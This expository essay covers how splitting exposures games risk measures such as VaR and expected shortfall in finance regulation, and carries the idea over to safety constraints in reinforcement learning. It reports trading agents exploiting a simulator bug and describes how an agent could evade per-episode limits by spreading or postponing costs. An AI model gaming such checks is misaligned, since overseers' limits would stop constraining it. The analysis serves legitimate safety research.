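In *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures*, Righi and Moresco (2020) extend Wang's set-up to units that use different risk measures. They suggest that the fragments could be business lines, agents or the times at which a firm sells its assets.

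### Networks of insurance companies

Solvency II requires an insurer to hold enough capital that its probability of ruin over the next year is at most 0.5%. In *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet*, Stefan Weber considers a corporate network whose separately regulated entities can sign contracts that redistribute the firm's future net worth among them.

With ten such entities, the tail levels add up to 5%. The group can then hold as little total capital as a single insurer would need if the rule allowed ruin once in 20 years instead of once in 200. With 200 entities, the levels add up to 1, and Weber proves that the total requirement can fall to what the firm would need if its best possible outcome were certain. The entities don't need to make enormous bets with one another, so suitable limits on position sizes wouldn't prevent this.

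Weber's theorem covers every risk measure that leaves out some fixed share of the worst outcomes. *Range-Value-at-Risk*, which discards the worst few outcomes and averages the next worst, therefore has the same weakness as VaR. Embrechts and colleagues prove that the discarded shares add up across units, so three units that each discard the worst 1% can together hide the worst 3%.

Averaging can even make it easier to push the total below zero. In Weber's example, two entities start with no risk, and the measure discards the worst quarter of outcomes and averages the rest. Entity A promises to pay entity B 600 in an event with probability 1/8. The payment falls within A's discarded quarter, so A's measure stays at 0. B's average includes the gain, so its measure falls by 600 × (1/8) / (3/4) = 100. The total is now −100, although the promise only moves money between the two entities. The gain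 would not lower B's VaR at the same level, because it is too rare to move the quantile. Weber considers results of this kind less important in practice, because the entities could drive the total down without limit only by taking on unlimited debts to each other.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2021) cite a later paper by Hamm, Knispel and Weber as an application of this theory to insurance networks. In numerical work from 2024, Liu, Mao and Wang find that splitting a loss typically reduces the total capital requirement significantly, by half for some common loss distributions. These calculations show what firms could do and aren't evidence that any firm has done it.

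### Uncertain probabilities and variable tail levels

A regulator that doesn't trust a single estimate of the probabilities could compute each unit's VaR under every plausible model and use the highest result. Liu, Mao and Wang trace this approach to the Basel rules for banks. They prove that the agent can still split its loss, but each piece now has to be rare under all the models.

Suppose the models put the chance of a late shipment anywhere between 12% and 18%. Three accounts are no longer enough to hide the loss, since each might bear it with probability 6%, but four are, because the highest probability for each is then 4.5%. Liu, Mao and Wang conclude that allowing for uncertainty changes only the level beyond which the measure leaves out the tail.

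Uncertainty about causes may not require an extra account. If the regulator can't tell whether storms or strikes cause most delays, but the total chance of a delay is 12% in all its models, a fair draw among three accounts still gives each a 4% chance of bearing the loss.

Another possible repair lets the tail level depend on the size of the loss. *Lambda Value-at-Risk* does this with a function Λ, so that a rule can permit large losses less often than small ones. In one version, the measure is the largest amount x for which the chance of losing more than x is at least Λ(x).

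Suppose Λ is 5% for amounts below 50 and 1% from 50 upwards. Each of the three shipment accounts has a 4% chance of losing 100, which is above 1%, so the measured risk of each rises from 0 to 100. But the agent can respond by opening thirteen accounts. Each then has about a 0.9% chance of bearing the loss, and its measured risk returns to 0. Liu and Schied (2025), in *Lambda Value-at-Risk under ambiguity and risk sharing*, combine variable tail levels with uncertain probabilities and find that the best splits still distribute tail events among the agents.

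Liu and Schied also study a restriction that requires all the parts to rise and fall together. Under some further assumptions, the agent then does best by giving the entire loss to one unit. For ordinary VaR with equal tail levels, the restriction removes any gain from splitting, because the VaRs of such parts add up to the VaR of the whole. It would also forbid the shipment scheme, in which one account loses 100 while the others lose nothing. But a regulator would need to see all the accounts together to enforce the restriction, and could then measure the total instead.

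### Splits that depend on exact probabilities

Splitting works against many versions of VaR, but a particular split can fail if the probabilities are slightly wrong. Suppose the chance of a late shipment is 15%, and three accounts each bear the loss with probability exactly 5%. Their reported VaRs total 0. If the true chance is 15.3%, each account bears the loss with probability 5.1%, and the total jumps to 300, three times the VaR of the undivided loss.

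Embrechts and colleagues prove a general version of this for losses with a continuous distribution. If even one unit uses VaR, no split that achieves the lowest possible total is robust, meaning a slight error in the model of the loss can cause a large change in the reported total. They see this as another argument against VaR.

Regulators can't count on a small error to expose the agent, because the agent can leave a margin. With four accounts instead of three, each bears the loss with probability 3.75%, and the reported total stays at 0 unless the true chance of a late shipment is above 20%.

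### What the agent needs

The results rely on assumptions that real rules and firms satisfy to varying degrees.

- *Payments can depend on finely described events.* Embrechts and colleagues assume that any event can be cut into smaller events of any probability. If the accounts could only distinguish "late" from "on time", each would have to bear a fixed part of every late shipment, and the total VaR would stay at 100. Weber's contracts depend on the firm's own future balance sheet, and he says that further work needs to base them on traded securities or other quantities that managers can't easily manipulate.
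- *The units agree on the probabilities.* The basic theorem uses one set of probabilities for everyone. Embrechts, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Quantile-based risk sharing with heterogeneous beliefs*, find that a coordinated split is still possible when units disagree, but that firms using VaR no longer reach a competitive equilibrium. For an agent that controls all the units, disagreement can be an advantage. Liu, Mao and Wang describe conditions under which the best split assigns the worst outcomes to the unit whose models treat them as relatively least likely.
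- *New units are free.* The shipment scheme needs three accounts, and hiding every possible loss under Solvency II could take 200 companies. Galichon suggests that a regulator could charge firms for complexity, with a penalty that rises with the number of units, though he doesn't work out how large it should be. Embrechts and colleagues conclude that regulators who use VaR have to restrict how far a firm can fragment itself.
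- *The units honour their promises.* An account with a VaR of 0 need not hold any capital, yet it owes 100 if the draw picks it. If the firm pays on its behalf, the loss has returned to the firm. If nobody pays, the loss falls on whoever the account owes. Weber warns that a group could deliberately let subsidiaries default at the expense of outsiders, even under rules that measure the group as a whole. He therefore recommends making the group jointly liable for its members' debts.
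- *Nobody measures the total.* The consolidated VaR of the shipment loss is 100 however the agent divides it. Solvency II does require consolidated calculations for many insurance groups, but Weber argues that a firm could design a network that doesn't legally count as a group, with some companies outside Europe. VaR gives it a reason to try, because separate measurement can produce a lower total. Under a coherent measure, the separate requirements would add up to at least the consolidated one, so the firm would want the regulator to treat it as a group.

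## What expected shortfall repairs and what it leaves open

The three-account scheme for the late shipment lowers summed VaR from 100 to 0, but it raises the summed ES that the firm has to report from 100 to 240. Each account has a 4% chance of losing 100, so its ES at the 5% level is 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80.

No other division of the shipment loss gets below 100 either. For any subadditive measure ρ and any parts that sum to L,

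ρ(L) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂ + … + Lₙ)

≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂) + … + ρ(Lₙ).

The second line applies subadditivity to the remaining parts until each has its own term. The left-hand side doesn't depend on which parts the agent chooses. Subadditivity is also necessary for this protection, as Wang notes, because any two losses that violate it give the agent a profitable split.

ES is subadditive because it equals the highest average loss over any 5% of outcomes. The firm's average loss over its worst 5% of outcomes is the sum of the accounts' average losses over those outcomes, and none of those averages can exceed the account's own ES. The accounts' ES figures therefore add up to at least the firm's ES. In the three-account scheme, the accounts have their worst losses in different outcomes, so the sum exceeds the firm's ES. With equal shares, the worst losses fall in the same outcomes, so the sum is exactly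 the firm's ES of 100.

Averaging every loss at or above VaR, a shortcut that Acerbi and Tasche warn against, removes this protection. Tasche points out that this average isn't subadditive in general. One loan of 50 with a 4% chance of default has a VaR of 0, so the shortcut averages over all outcomes and gives 2. Two such independent loans together have a VaR of 50, and the shortcut gives about 51. Under a rule that uses this shortcut, an agent could report 4 instead of about 51 by measuring the loans separately.

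Summed ES is also useful to an inspector who can see each account but not how the accounts move together. Tasche notes that the sum is an upper bound on the ES of the total, and that the two are equal when all the losses rise and fall together. But the bound can be far too high, as with the hundred independent loans of 1, which had a summed ES of 80 and a true ES of about 8.5.

### A cap on each account

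If the rule only requires each account to have an ES of at most 80, all three shipment accounts pass, although the whole loss has an ES of 100 and would fail the same limit.

Equal shares, like those in the purchasing agent's six accounts, work even better. Two accounts with an ES of 50 each both pass, and no two-way split can bring the larger figure below 50, because the two must sum to at least 100. An agent would therefore split its exposure into mutually exclusive losses to beat summed VaR, but into equal shares to beat a cap on ES.

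ES does have one advantage over VaR. If the rule also limits the agent to n accounts, capping each account's ES at c guarantees that the total ES is at most nc. For example, three accounts capped at 80 can't have a total ES above 240. VaR gives no such guarantee, since the three shipment accounts each have a VaR of 0 but the firm's VaR is 100. The ES guarantee is loose, though, and holds only if every account is counted.

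### Why convexity is not enough

Some risk theorists consider coherence too strong. In 2002 Föllmer and Schied introduced *convex* risk measures, which keep monotonicity and translation invariance but replace subadditivity and homogeneity with a weaker condition:

ρ(wL₁ + (1 − w)L₂) ≤ wρ(L₁) + (1 − w)ρ(L₂), for any w between 0 and 1.

Under a convex risk measure, the risk of a weighted average of two exposures is never more than the average of their risks with the same weights, so diversification can still lower measured risk. But doubling a position can more than double its measured risk, which seems right for a holding that is hard to sell in bulk.

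The standard example is the *entropic* risk measure, (1/g) log E[exp(gL)], where a larger g gives more weight to large losses. With g = 0.1, a 4% chance of losing 100 measures about 67.8. The agent can reduce this by dividing the loss into equal shares:

| Number of equal shares | Sum of the entropic risks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.8 |
| 2 | 38.6 |
| 10 | 6.65 |
| 100 | 4.20 |
| Limit | 4 |

The limit is the expected loss. To see why, write out the sum for n shares:

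n × (1/g) log E[exp(gL/n)] = (1/(g/n)) log E[exp((g/n)L)].

The right-hand side is the entropic risk of the undivided loss with g/n in place of g. Splitting the loss across ten accounts therefore cuts the rule's aversion to large losses to a tenth, and with enough accounts the rule comes close to measuring just the average loss.

Under a convex measure, risk can grow faster than the size of a position, so an agent can lower its total measured risk by splitting the position into small parts that are measured separately. If ρ(0) = 0, convexity implies that n × ρ(L/n) is never more than ρ(L), while subadditivity implies that it is never less. A measure with both properties must therefore scale exactly with size, which makes it coherent. This agrees with Wang's theorem that convex measures which depend only on the distribution of the loss always have limited regulatory arbitrage, and have none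 only if they are coherent. Splitting reduces measured risk less than it does with VaR, whose sum can fall without limit, but in the example it still removes 94% of the measured risk.

Costs can make the agent stop splitting earlier. *Risk Sharing for Capital Requirements with Multidimensional Security Markets* (Liebrich and Svindland, 2018) considers how a financial institution should split a loss among subsidiaries when there are transaction costs. If each account in the example costs 1 to run and the agent minimises measured risk plus costs, it does best with seven accounts, for a total of about 15.4, still far below 67.8.

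Righi and Moresco classify the same entropic measure as free of regulatory arbitrage. The disagreement comes from their definition, which gives each unit a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and applies those weights both to the losses the units hold and to the risks the rule adds up. In effect, the rule scales an account with a weight of one tenth up to the size of the whole firm, measures its risk, and takes a tenth of the result. An account that bears 10 of a 100 loss then contributes 6.78 instead of 0.665, and ten such accounts contribute 67.8.

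Under this definition, convexity rules out arbitrage, while subadditivity alone guarantees only that any arbitrage is finite. ES is safe under both definitions because it has both properties, but VaR is safe under neither. The weighted definition suits a regulator who sets the weights in advance. It doesn't describe a rule that measures each account and adds up the results, so it doesn't guarantee safety where an agent can open accounts freely.

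### Favourable bets that make the limit void

Some weaknesses of ES have nothing to do with splitting. Suppose the purchasing agent, whose losses have an ES of 262, faces a limit of 100 on its total ES. It sells insurance against an event with a probability of 0.1%. If the event doesn't happen, the agent gains 340, and if it does, the agent loses 8,500. The ES of this bet is

(0.001 × 8,500 − 0.049 × 340) / 0.05 = −163.2.

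The figure is negative because most of the worst 5% of outcomes are still gains. Because ES is subadditive, the agent's total ES is now at most 262 − 163.2 = 98.8, so the agent passes. Ten such policies on the same event would lower the bound by 1,632 and expose the firm to a loss of 85,000.

Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, call such a position a *ρ-arbitrage*. It costs nothing, has a measured risk of zero or less, and has some chance of making money. They prove that a limit based on a coherent measure fails to restrain the most reckless kind of trader if and only if the market contains a ρ-arbitrage. The trader can add it to any other position, at any scale, without raising the measured risk. The proof assumes that trades of any size are available at the same price per unit.

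In the insurance example, ES is the expected payout divided by the tail level α, minus the premium, so at the 5% level the example works only if the premium is at least 20 times the expected payout. Armstrong and Brigo prove a condition of the same form for markets where every payoff has a price. Leaving interest aside, an ES-arbitrage exists if and only if insurance against some outcomes costs at least 1/α times the expected payout. In the Black–Scholes model, the textbook model of option prices, such outcomes typically exist however small α is.

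In *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, Martin Herdegen and Nazem Khan reach a similar conclusion for investors who maximise expected return. They prove that only a risk measure as strict as using the largest possible loss can rule out ρ-arbitrage in general. The limit fails here because the market is too favourable, without the splitting involved in Wang's result.

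It is uncertain how often real markets are that favourable. If returns are normally distributed, whether the limit works at a given tail level depends on the Sharpe ratio, the expected return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation. Herdegen and Khan calculate that with a Sharpe ratio of 2.5, the limit fails at tail levels above about 1.6%, including the 2.5% level in the Basel III banking rules. Armstrong and Brigo consider ratios this high unrealistic for investments of a year or less. But when they examined options on the S&P 500, the result depended heavily on the probability model. Under two plausible fat-tailed models, one fitted to past returns and the other to option prices, ES limits failed even at very low tail levels.

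Selling more of the insurance isn't gaming in the strict sense, because it increases gains as well as losses, so neither distribution dominates the other. But it shows that a coherent risk measure can permit enormous losses even when applied to consolidated exposure.

Armstrong and Brigo blame homogeneity and recommend convex measures instead. The entropic measure with g = 0.1 does catch the bet, giving it a risk of about 8,430. But homogeneity also prevents an agent from lowering its measured risk by splitting a bet into equal shares. If the agent divides this bet among 170 accounts, each of which gains 2 or loses 50, the entropic risk of each is about −0.34, and the rule flags none of them. A convex measure is therefore better for a rule that measures the total, while a coherent one is safer for a rule that adds up separately measured risks.

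The same trade-off affects Armstrong and Brigo's other proposal, a limit on expected utility. They show that such limits work in markets with finitely many assets and no true arbitrage (a free chance of profit with no risk of loss). Utility must fall more than proportionally as the loss grows, as it does when the limit is on the average squared loss. A 4% chance of losing 100 has an average squared loss of 400. Booking the same gamble as ten equal shares gives each share an average squared loss of 4, for a total of 40.

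### Agents who do not bear their worst losses

Armstrong and Brigo's most reckless trader cares about gains but is indifferent between losing a little and losing everything. Real traders have a milder version of this incentive because they can lose no more than their job and reputation. A bank's shareholders also have limited liability. If a ρ-arbitrage exists, the reckless trader can reach any expected gain while staying within the ES limit, even when starting from heavy debt. Under mild conditions, the same trades are arbitrarily bad for a risk manager who dislikes large losses. Wang likewise observes in *Risk Aversion in Regulatory Capital Principles* that a manager with limited liability need not be risk-averse, whereas a regulator cares about the loss to society.

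Profits that benefit only a firm's owners can also lower its ES. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance of ending up 1,000 short of what it owes and otherwise makes a profit. With a profit of 100, its ES at the 5% level is (0.01 × 1,000 − 0.04 × 100) / 0.05 = 120, so it fails a test that requires an ES of at most 0. With a profit of 300, its ES is −40 and it passes, but its creditors still face a 1% chance of a shortfall of 1,000. Koch-Medina and Munari (2016), in *Unexpected shortfalls of Expected Shortfall*, conclude that rules based on ES don't necessarily protect creditors much better than rules based on VaR.

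Counting profits as zero before computing ES would give 200 in both cases. *Diversification, protection of liability holders and regulatory arbitrage* (Koch-Medina, Munari and Šikić, 2015) proves that if a test ignores profits in this way, is coherent and satisfies a technical continuity condition, it can only be a simple stress test, which forbids any default in a chosen set of scenarios and ignores all the others.

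A test that tolerates limited defaults cannot scale with size, so a firm can again pass by splitting. If the rule allows each firm an ES of 100 with profits counted as zero, the firm above has an ES of 200 and fails. If it splits into two companies that each fall short by 500, each has an ES of 100 and passes. Koch-Medina and colleagues add that the usual theory may be too crude here because it leaves out ways a firm's profits might benefit its creditors or society.

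Expected shortfall (ES) can also allow a form of arbitrage between countries. Regulators typically apply the same test in their own currencies. A value-at-risk (VaR) test of this kind gives the same answer in every currency because it only checks how often the firm ends up short, and changing currency doesn't turn a shortfall into a surplus. ES depends on amounts, so a varying exchange rate can change the result.

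Suppose a position loses 100 with probability 2% and gains 50 otherwise. Its ES in the home currency is 10, so it fails a test that requires ES to be at most 0. If the home currency halves in value whenever the loss occurs, a foreign regulator measures that loss as 50 and the ES as −10. The agent can then pass by moving the whole position abroad, even though its losses in the home currency stay the same. This is gaming in the strict sense, and consolidated measurement prevents it only if the rule also fixes the currency.

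### Checking the reported figure

ES is also harder for a regulator to verify than VaR. Wang's lectures describe a regulator who can't see a bank's internal model and so charges a daily penalty based on the reported VaR and the actual loss. At the 5% level, the penalty can be 0.95 for each unit by which the loss exceeds the reported VaR and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. The bank minimises its expected penalty by reporting its true VaR.

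Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2011 that no such penalty works for ES alone. Wang reports that risk managers strongly dispute how much this matters, since ES can be checked against later losses in other ways, though these depend on a model. An agent that can influence the model may therefore find it easier to lower its ES by leaving out losses than by rearranging them.

### A trading agent that exploited its simulator

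In one experiment, a trained agent did this. In *Empirical Limits of Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning versus Gas-Aware Routing in Deterministic DeFi*, Gautam B. (2026) trained agents to sell a large cryptocurrency holding on a simulated exchange. A formula sets the price, so a large sale pushes it down. The simulator includes an attacker who can see a pending sale, trade just ahead of it and reverse the trade afterwards, at the seller's expense. The attacker acts only when the profit exceeds the transaction fee.

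In each of 20 rounds, the agent decides what fraction of its remaining holding to sell. Its objective is its expected revenue minus a weight times the ES of its loss, where the loss is the negative of its total revenue over the 20 rounds. Gautam B. trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm, using five weights (including zero) and five random seeds for each. Each run lasted a million steps.

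An early version of the simulator had a bug. At the end of the 20 rounds, it sold whatever the agent still held in one trade, but without giving the attacker a chance to act. The agents learned to wait and let this final sale happen. Gautam B. then fixed the bug and tested the same trained agents again:

| Weight on ES | Average revenue with the bug | Average revenue after the repair | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
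| 0 | 167,757 | 46,845 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 159,229 | 51,095 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 167,900 | 52,795 | 69% |
| 1.0 | 168,359 | 37,387 | 78% |
| 3.0 | 168,406 | 19,792 | 88% |

For comparison, a simple hand-written strategy that sells as much as it can each round without provoking an attack earned 58,751 in the repaired simulator.

Gautam B. argues that agents with a higher weight on ES exploited the bug more because the final sale's result was unusually steady. The results at the two highest weights, 1 and 3, fit this explanation. These agents had the largest drops, and their revenue with the bug barely varied between seeds, with standard deviations of 45 and 22, compared with 1,108 for agents with no penalty.

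But the agents with no ES penalty also lost 72% of their revenue, more than those with weights of 0.1 and 0.3. The bug was worth exploiting for the extra revenue alone, so the results don't show that an ES penalty causes this behaviour. At most, a strong penalty made it worse. The evidence also comes from a single simulator, with only five seeds per weight.

When Gautam B. retrained agents in the repaired simulator with a smaller holding to sell, the penalty had no visible benefit. The best agents were trained without it and earned 79% as much as the hand-written strategy. Positive weights on the penalty lowered average revenue by roughly 11,000 to 22,000.

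In the experiment, the agent combined its sales into one trade instead of splitting them, and the ES penalty already applied to its total revenue over all 20 rounds. The agent found a loss that the simulator left out, and a subadditive measure does not protect against that.

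## Splitting across steps and episodes

An agent can also divide its exposure over time. In reinforcement learning, a *step* is one decision and its immediate result, and an *episode* is one complete run of a task, after which the environment usually resets to a starting state. If a rule limits the risk of each step or episode separately, the agent gets a new allowance each time, as the purchasing agent did with each new account. It gets these allowances without setting anything up, because it produces more steps and episodes as it keeps working.

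### How small risks compound

If each of n independent episodes causes harm with probability p, the chance of harm in at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each episode carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one bad outcome is 9.6% after 10 episodes, 50% after 69 and 63.4% after 100. Cutting the risk to 0.1% only delays the problem, since the chance still reaches 63.2% after 1,000 episodes. The same arithmetic applies to many copies of an agent running at once, and to moral rules that permit any single act below some probability of harm.

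The formula assumes independence. Suppose that 100 episodes each cause harm with probability 1%:

| How the harms are related | Chance of any harm | Expected number of harmful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| At most one episode can cause harm | 100% | 1 |
| Independent | 63.4% | 1 |
| One cause affects all the episodes | 1% | 1 |

A shared cause makes harm least likely, but when it does strike, all 100 episodes go wrong together.

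An agent that runs indefinitely with the same independent risk of harm in each episode is almost certain to cause harm eventually. To keep the overall risk under a fixed limit, the agent has to reduce its risk per episode over time. For example, if the risk is 1% in the first episode and halves in each later one, the overall chance of harm stays below 2% however long the agent runs.

### A risk budget for the whole run

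Call it a *breach* when the agent exceeds some safety limit, and let Aₜ be the event of a breach at step t. A rule can limit breaches in two ways:

- A *per-step constraint* requires P(Aₜ) ≤ α for every step t.
- A *joint chance constraint* requires P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ α for the whole run.

The joint constraint is harder to check because it depends on how breaches at different steps are related. Boole's inequality gets around this:

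P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ).

To see why it holds, let N be the number of steps with a breach. N is at least 1 whenever there is any breach, so the probability of a breach can't exceed the expected value of N, which is the sum on the right.

A planner can therefore treat α as a *risk budget*. It gives each step a share αₜ, with the shares adding up to at most α, and plans each step so that P(Aₜ) ≤ αₜ. The joint constraint then holds whether or not the breaches are independent.

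Suppose a survey drone flies ten legs and must keep its overall chance of straying into restricted airspace to 5%. Nine legs carry a risk of 0.1% each, and the tenth, along a windy ridge, carries a risk of 3%. Splitting the 5% equally allows 0.5% per leg, which forces a detour around the ridge. But the ten risks add up to 3.9%, so an uneven split permits the direct route.

The method is conservative because Boole's inequality counts overlapping breaches more than once. The overcount is small when breaches are rare and independent. Ten legs at 0.5% each have a true joint risk of 4.9%, almost the full 5%. But if the same faulty compass causes every breach, the true joint risk is 0.5%, and the planner uses only a tenth of the risk it could have taken. If a breach ends the run, as a crash would, breaches can't overlap, so the probabilities of the drone crashing on each leg add up exactly to its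 total probability of crashing.

A risk budget also resists splitting. If the agent relabels one leg as two, the two must share that leg's allotment, whereas a per-step constraint would give each the full 0.5%. The same fix works for VaR. Three accounts, each at the 5% level, could hide a 12% chance of losing 100 because their tail levels added up to 15%. If the regulator makes the three tail levels add up to 5%, the theorem of Embrechts and colleagues implies that the accounts' VaRs add up to at least the 5% VaR of the whole loss, which is 100. The regulator still has to know how many accounts there are.

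### What risk-constrained training limits

Tangri and Calliess place their limit on each episode. Their algorithm, Canary, adds a running total of the cost to the agent's state, and this total resets to zero at the start of every episode.

Canary doesn't estimate the chance of a breach by counting breaches, which are rare and therefore give a noisy estimate. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance using only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the episode's cost. For a limit ℓ above the mean,

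P(cost ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

To keep the right-hand side at or below a tolerance ε, the agent needs a margin ℓ − μ of at least σ√(1/ε − 1). At a tolerance of 2%, that is seven standard deviations, whereas about two would be enough if costs were normally distributed.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks with a 2% tolerance and 30 random seeds each. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery and is penalized for the energy it uses. In PointGoal, a robot is penalized for entering hazardous areas on its way to a target, and in IcyLake, an agent is penalized for each icy tile it crosses. The last column below shows the compounding formula applied to their results, assuming episodes are independent.

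| Task | Cost limit per episode | Chance of a breach per episode | Seeds within the 2% tolerance | Reward, compared with an unconstrained agent | Chance of a breach in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 150 | 0.2% | 100% | 81 against 1,321 | 18% |
| PointGoal | 100 | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 against 69.0 | 67% |
| IcyLake | 5.5 | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 against 1.0 | 80% |

The unconstrained agents broke the limit in 31% to 69% of episodes, so Canary makes each episode much safer, but it earns much less reward on two of the tasks. A competing method that limits ES matched Canary's share of safe seeds on PointGoal and earned more reward (6.4), but it was less reliable on the other two tasks.

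Some of Canary's caution is justified, because breaches were far more common than a normal distribution would predict. On EcoAnt, the trained agents typically ended up with a margin of 6.1 standard deviations. A normal distribution would put the chance of a breach at around one in a billion, but the actual rate was about two million times higher. On PointGoal, the typical margin was 5.0 standard deviations, which would put the chance at around one in ten million, and the actual rate was about thirty thousand times higher.

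Limiting the chance of any breach in 100 episodes to 2% would leave 0.02% for each episode and raise Canary's required margin from 7 standard deviations to about 71. Counting breaches directly would avoid this margin, but Tangri and Calliess's analysis implies that estimating the smaller probability with the same relative precision would take about 100 times as many episodes.

In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) limit the ES of the cost at a randomly chosen moment in the agent's run, with early moments more likely to be chosen than later ones. The limit therefore applies to the states the agent visits and the actions it takes there, not to each episode's total cost or to each step separately.

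Optimised certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that includes ES, which one can write as

ES(L) = the minimum over t of t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / α.

For any fixed t, the expression is an ordinary expected value, so a standard learning algorithm can train the agent. An outer loop adjusts t and the size of the penalty for exceeding the limit.

Pooling moments in this way hides whether the risky ones cluster. Suppose one robot drives too fast at 1% of steps, independently, while another drives too fast throughout one episode in a hundred and never otherwise. Both have the same distribution of speed at a random moment, so the limit can't distinguish them. But if episodes last 100 steps, the worst 1% of episodes contain about 4 speeding steps on average for the first robot and 100 for the second. The difference matters if damage builds up, but not if only momentary speed is dangerous.

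Lee and colleagues tested their method on Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, and added random noise to every action. In the navigation tasks, a robot pays 1 for each step at which it breaks a safety rule:

| Task | Cost per episode, unconstrained | Cost per episode with the limit | Reward, unconstrained | Reward with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
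| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

They conclude that the method can strictly prevent violations. But each figure averages only the last ten evaluation episodes, and even if ten independent episodes pass without a violation, the risk per episode could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. In separate tests on walking and running robots, t settled at the speed that marks the start of the tail, as the theory predicts.

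Many training methods also *discount* later costs, so an agent can lower its measured cost by waiting. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, a cost of 60 after 100 steps counts as 22. Tangri and Calliess allow discounting in their theory but turn it off in their experiments. In Lee and colleagues' method, harmless early steps make later bad moments a smaller share of the total. Lee and colleagues point out that at very small tail levels, the measure still responds to rare costs far in the future, so waiting helps the agent less at those levels.

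### A job of 60 under a limit of 25

Suppose a robot must release 60 units of dirty water into a pond to pump out a flooded basement. The rule allows at most 25 units per episode, so doing the whole job in one episode breaks it. Three episodes of 20 units comply, because the running total resets to zero each episode.

If the pond clears completely between episodes, splitting the job makes it safer, because the pond never holds more than 20 units. If each unit does the same small amount of damage whatever is already in the pond, splitting doesn't change the total damage. In that case the split meets the definition of gaming, but it does no more damage than three unrelated jobs of 20, which the rule already permits.

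Releasing the water over several episodes is harmful if it stays in the pond and the fish die once 50 units have built up. The third episode's release kills them even though it is no larger than the first. A limit on each episode can't prevent this unless it accounts for what earlier episodes left behind.

Large losses in different episodes can also share a cause. Suppose each episode normally has a loss of 20, but a faulty sensor raises the loss to 100 with probability 1%. If the objective tolerates a 2% chance of exceeding 25, every episode passes.

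| Sensor faults in the three episodes | Chance that any episode exceeds 25 | Largest possible total | ES of the total at the 2% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.0% | 300 | about 141 |
| One fault affects all three | 1% | 300 | 180 |

A joint chance constraint at 2% would reject the independent faults and accept the shared one, even though the shared fault has the worse ES. Since the constraint depends only on whether a breach occurs, it favours arrangements in which everything fails at once. A limit on the ES of the total doesn't have this problem.

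### When splitting pays the agent

An agent that can pass a limit by splitting its work may have no incentive to do so. If the environment resets after every episode, a partly drained basement fills up again, so three episodes of 20 never empty it. If the agent's reward also comes only from the current episode, it gains nothing by moving risk to the next one.

This changes if the basement stays partly drained between episodes. An agent rewarded for each unit it pumps will pump as much as the limit allows in every episode, and will eventually drain the basement without planning beyond the current episode. It may also postpone losses, for example by skipping pump maintenance so that the breakdown comes in the next episode. This helps it stay within the current limit while earning the same reward.

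Reward can also carry over between episodes. If training rewards total work over several episodes but limits the cost of each episode separately, the agent has a reason to plan how to spread costs across them.

A person or another program may also split the exposure instead of the agent. If the system rejects an operator's job at a cost of 60, the operator might resubmit it as three smaller jobs, or a scheduling program might restart the agent until the basement is dry. Even if the agent is indifferent to later episodes, the system as a whole would still exceed the intended limit.

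The experiments with Canary and with Lee and colleagues' method don't test these possibilities. Their agents start each episode afresh and can't choose how many episodes to run, so the results are not evidence that trained agents split costs across episodes.

The pumping job is simple to fix once someone has decided which episodes belong together. The running total carries over between episodes instead of restarting at zero, so the second episode starts at 20 and the third at 40. The agent then reaches the limit of 25 partway through the second episode. If the pond slowly clears, the total can fall between episodes at the same rate.

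### Quantilizers and repeated choices

An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility may choose something extreme that its designers failed to rule out. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative called the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best few percent of a set of ordinary actions (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). Its guarantee doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of harm.

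In more detail, a quantilizer starts with a base distribution D, such as the actions a person would take and how often. It ranks these actions by expected utility and samples from the top share q according to D. If q is 0.1, it chooses from the top 10%. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

If we multiply both sides by each action's harm and sum over all actions, we find that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The factor is 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01. The proof requires only that harm is never negative, so the designers don't have to know which actions are harmful.

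This guarantee covers a single choice. If the quantilizer makes n choices and the harm from each depends only on that choice, total expected harm is still at most 1/q times the total under the base distribution, although both totals grow with n. But if the harm depends on a sequence of n choices, that sequence can be up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as under the base distribution.

Suppose a disaster requires six particular decisions in a row, and a person would make each one independently with probability 10%, causing the disaster once in a million attempts. If each of these decisions also makes up the top 10% by expected utility at its step, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses one step at a time makes all six with certainty. The bound of 10⁶ times the original risk gives no protection here, because it equals a probability of 1. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated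 games.

One solution is to choose a whole plan at once. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) does this for tasks with many steps by treating complete policies as the actions. The factor of 1/q then applies once per episode, so the disaster has a probability of at most one in 100,000 in each episode. If the agent samples a new plan for each of 1,000 episodes, the chance of any disaster is at most 1%, by Boole's inequality.

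A designer who needs step-by-step choices can divide the factor among them like a risk budget, except that the factors multiply rather than add. If the overall factor must stay at 10 over six choices, each choice has to come from roughly the top 68% of actions, since (1/0.68)⁶ is about 10. With so little selection at each step, the agent is not much better than the person it imitates.

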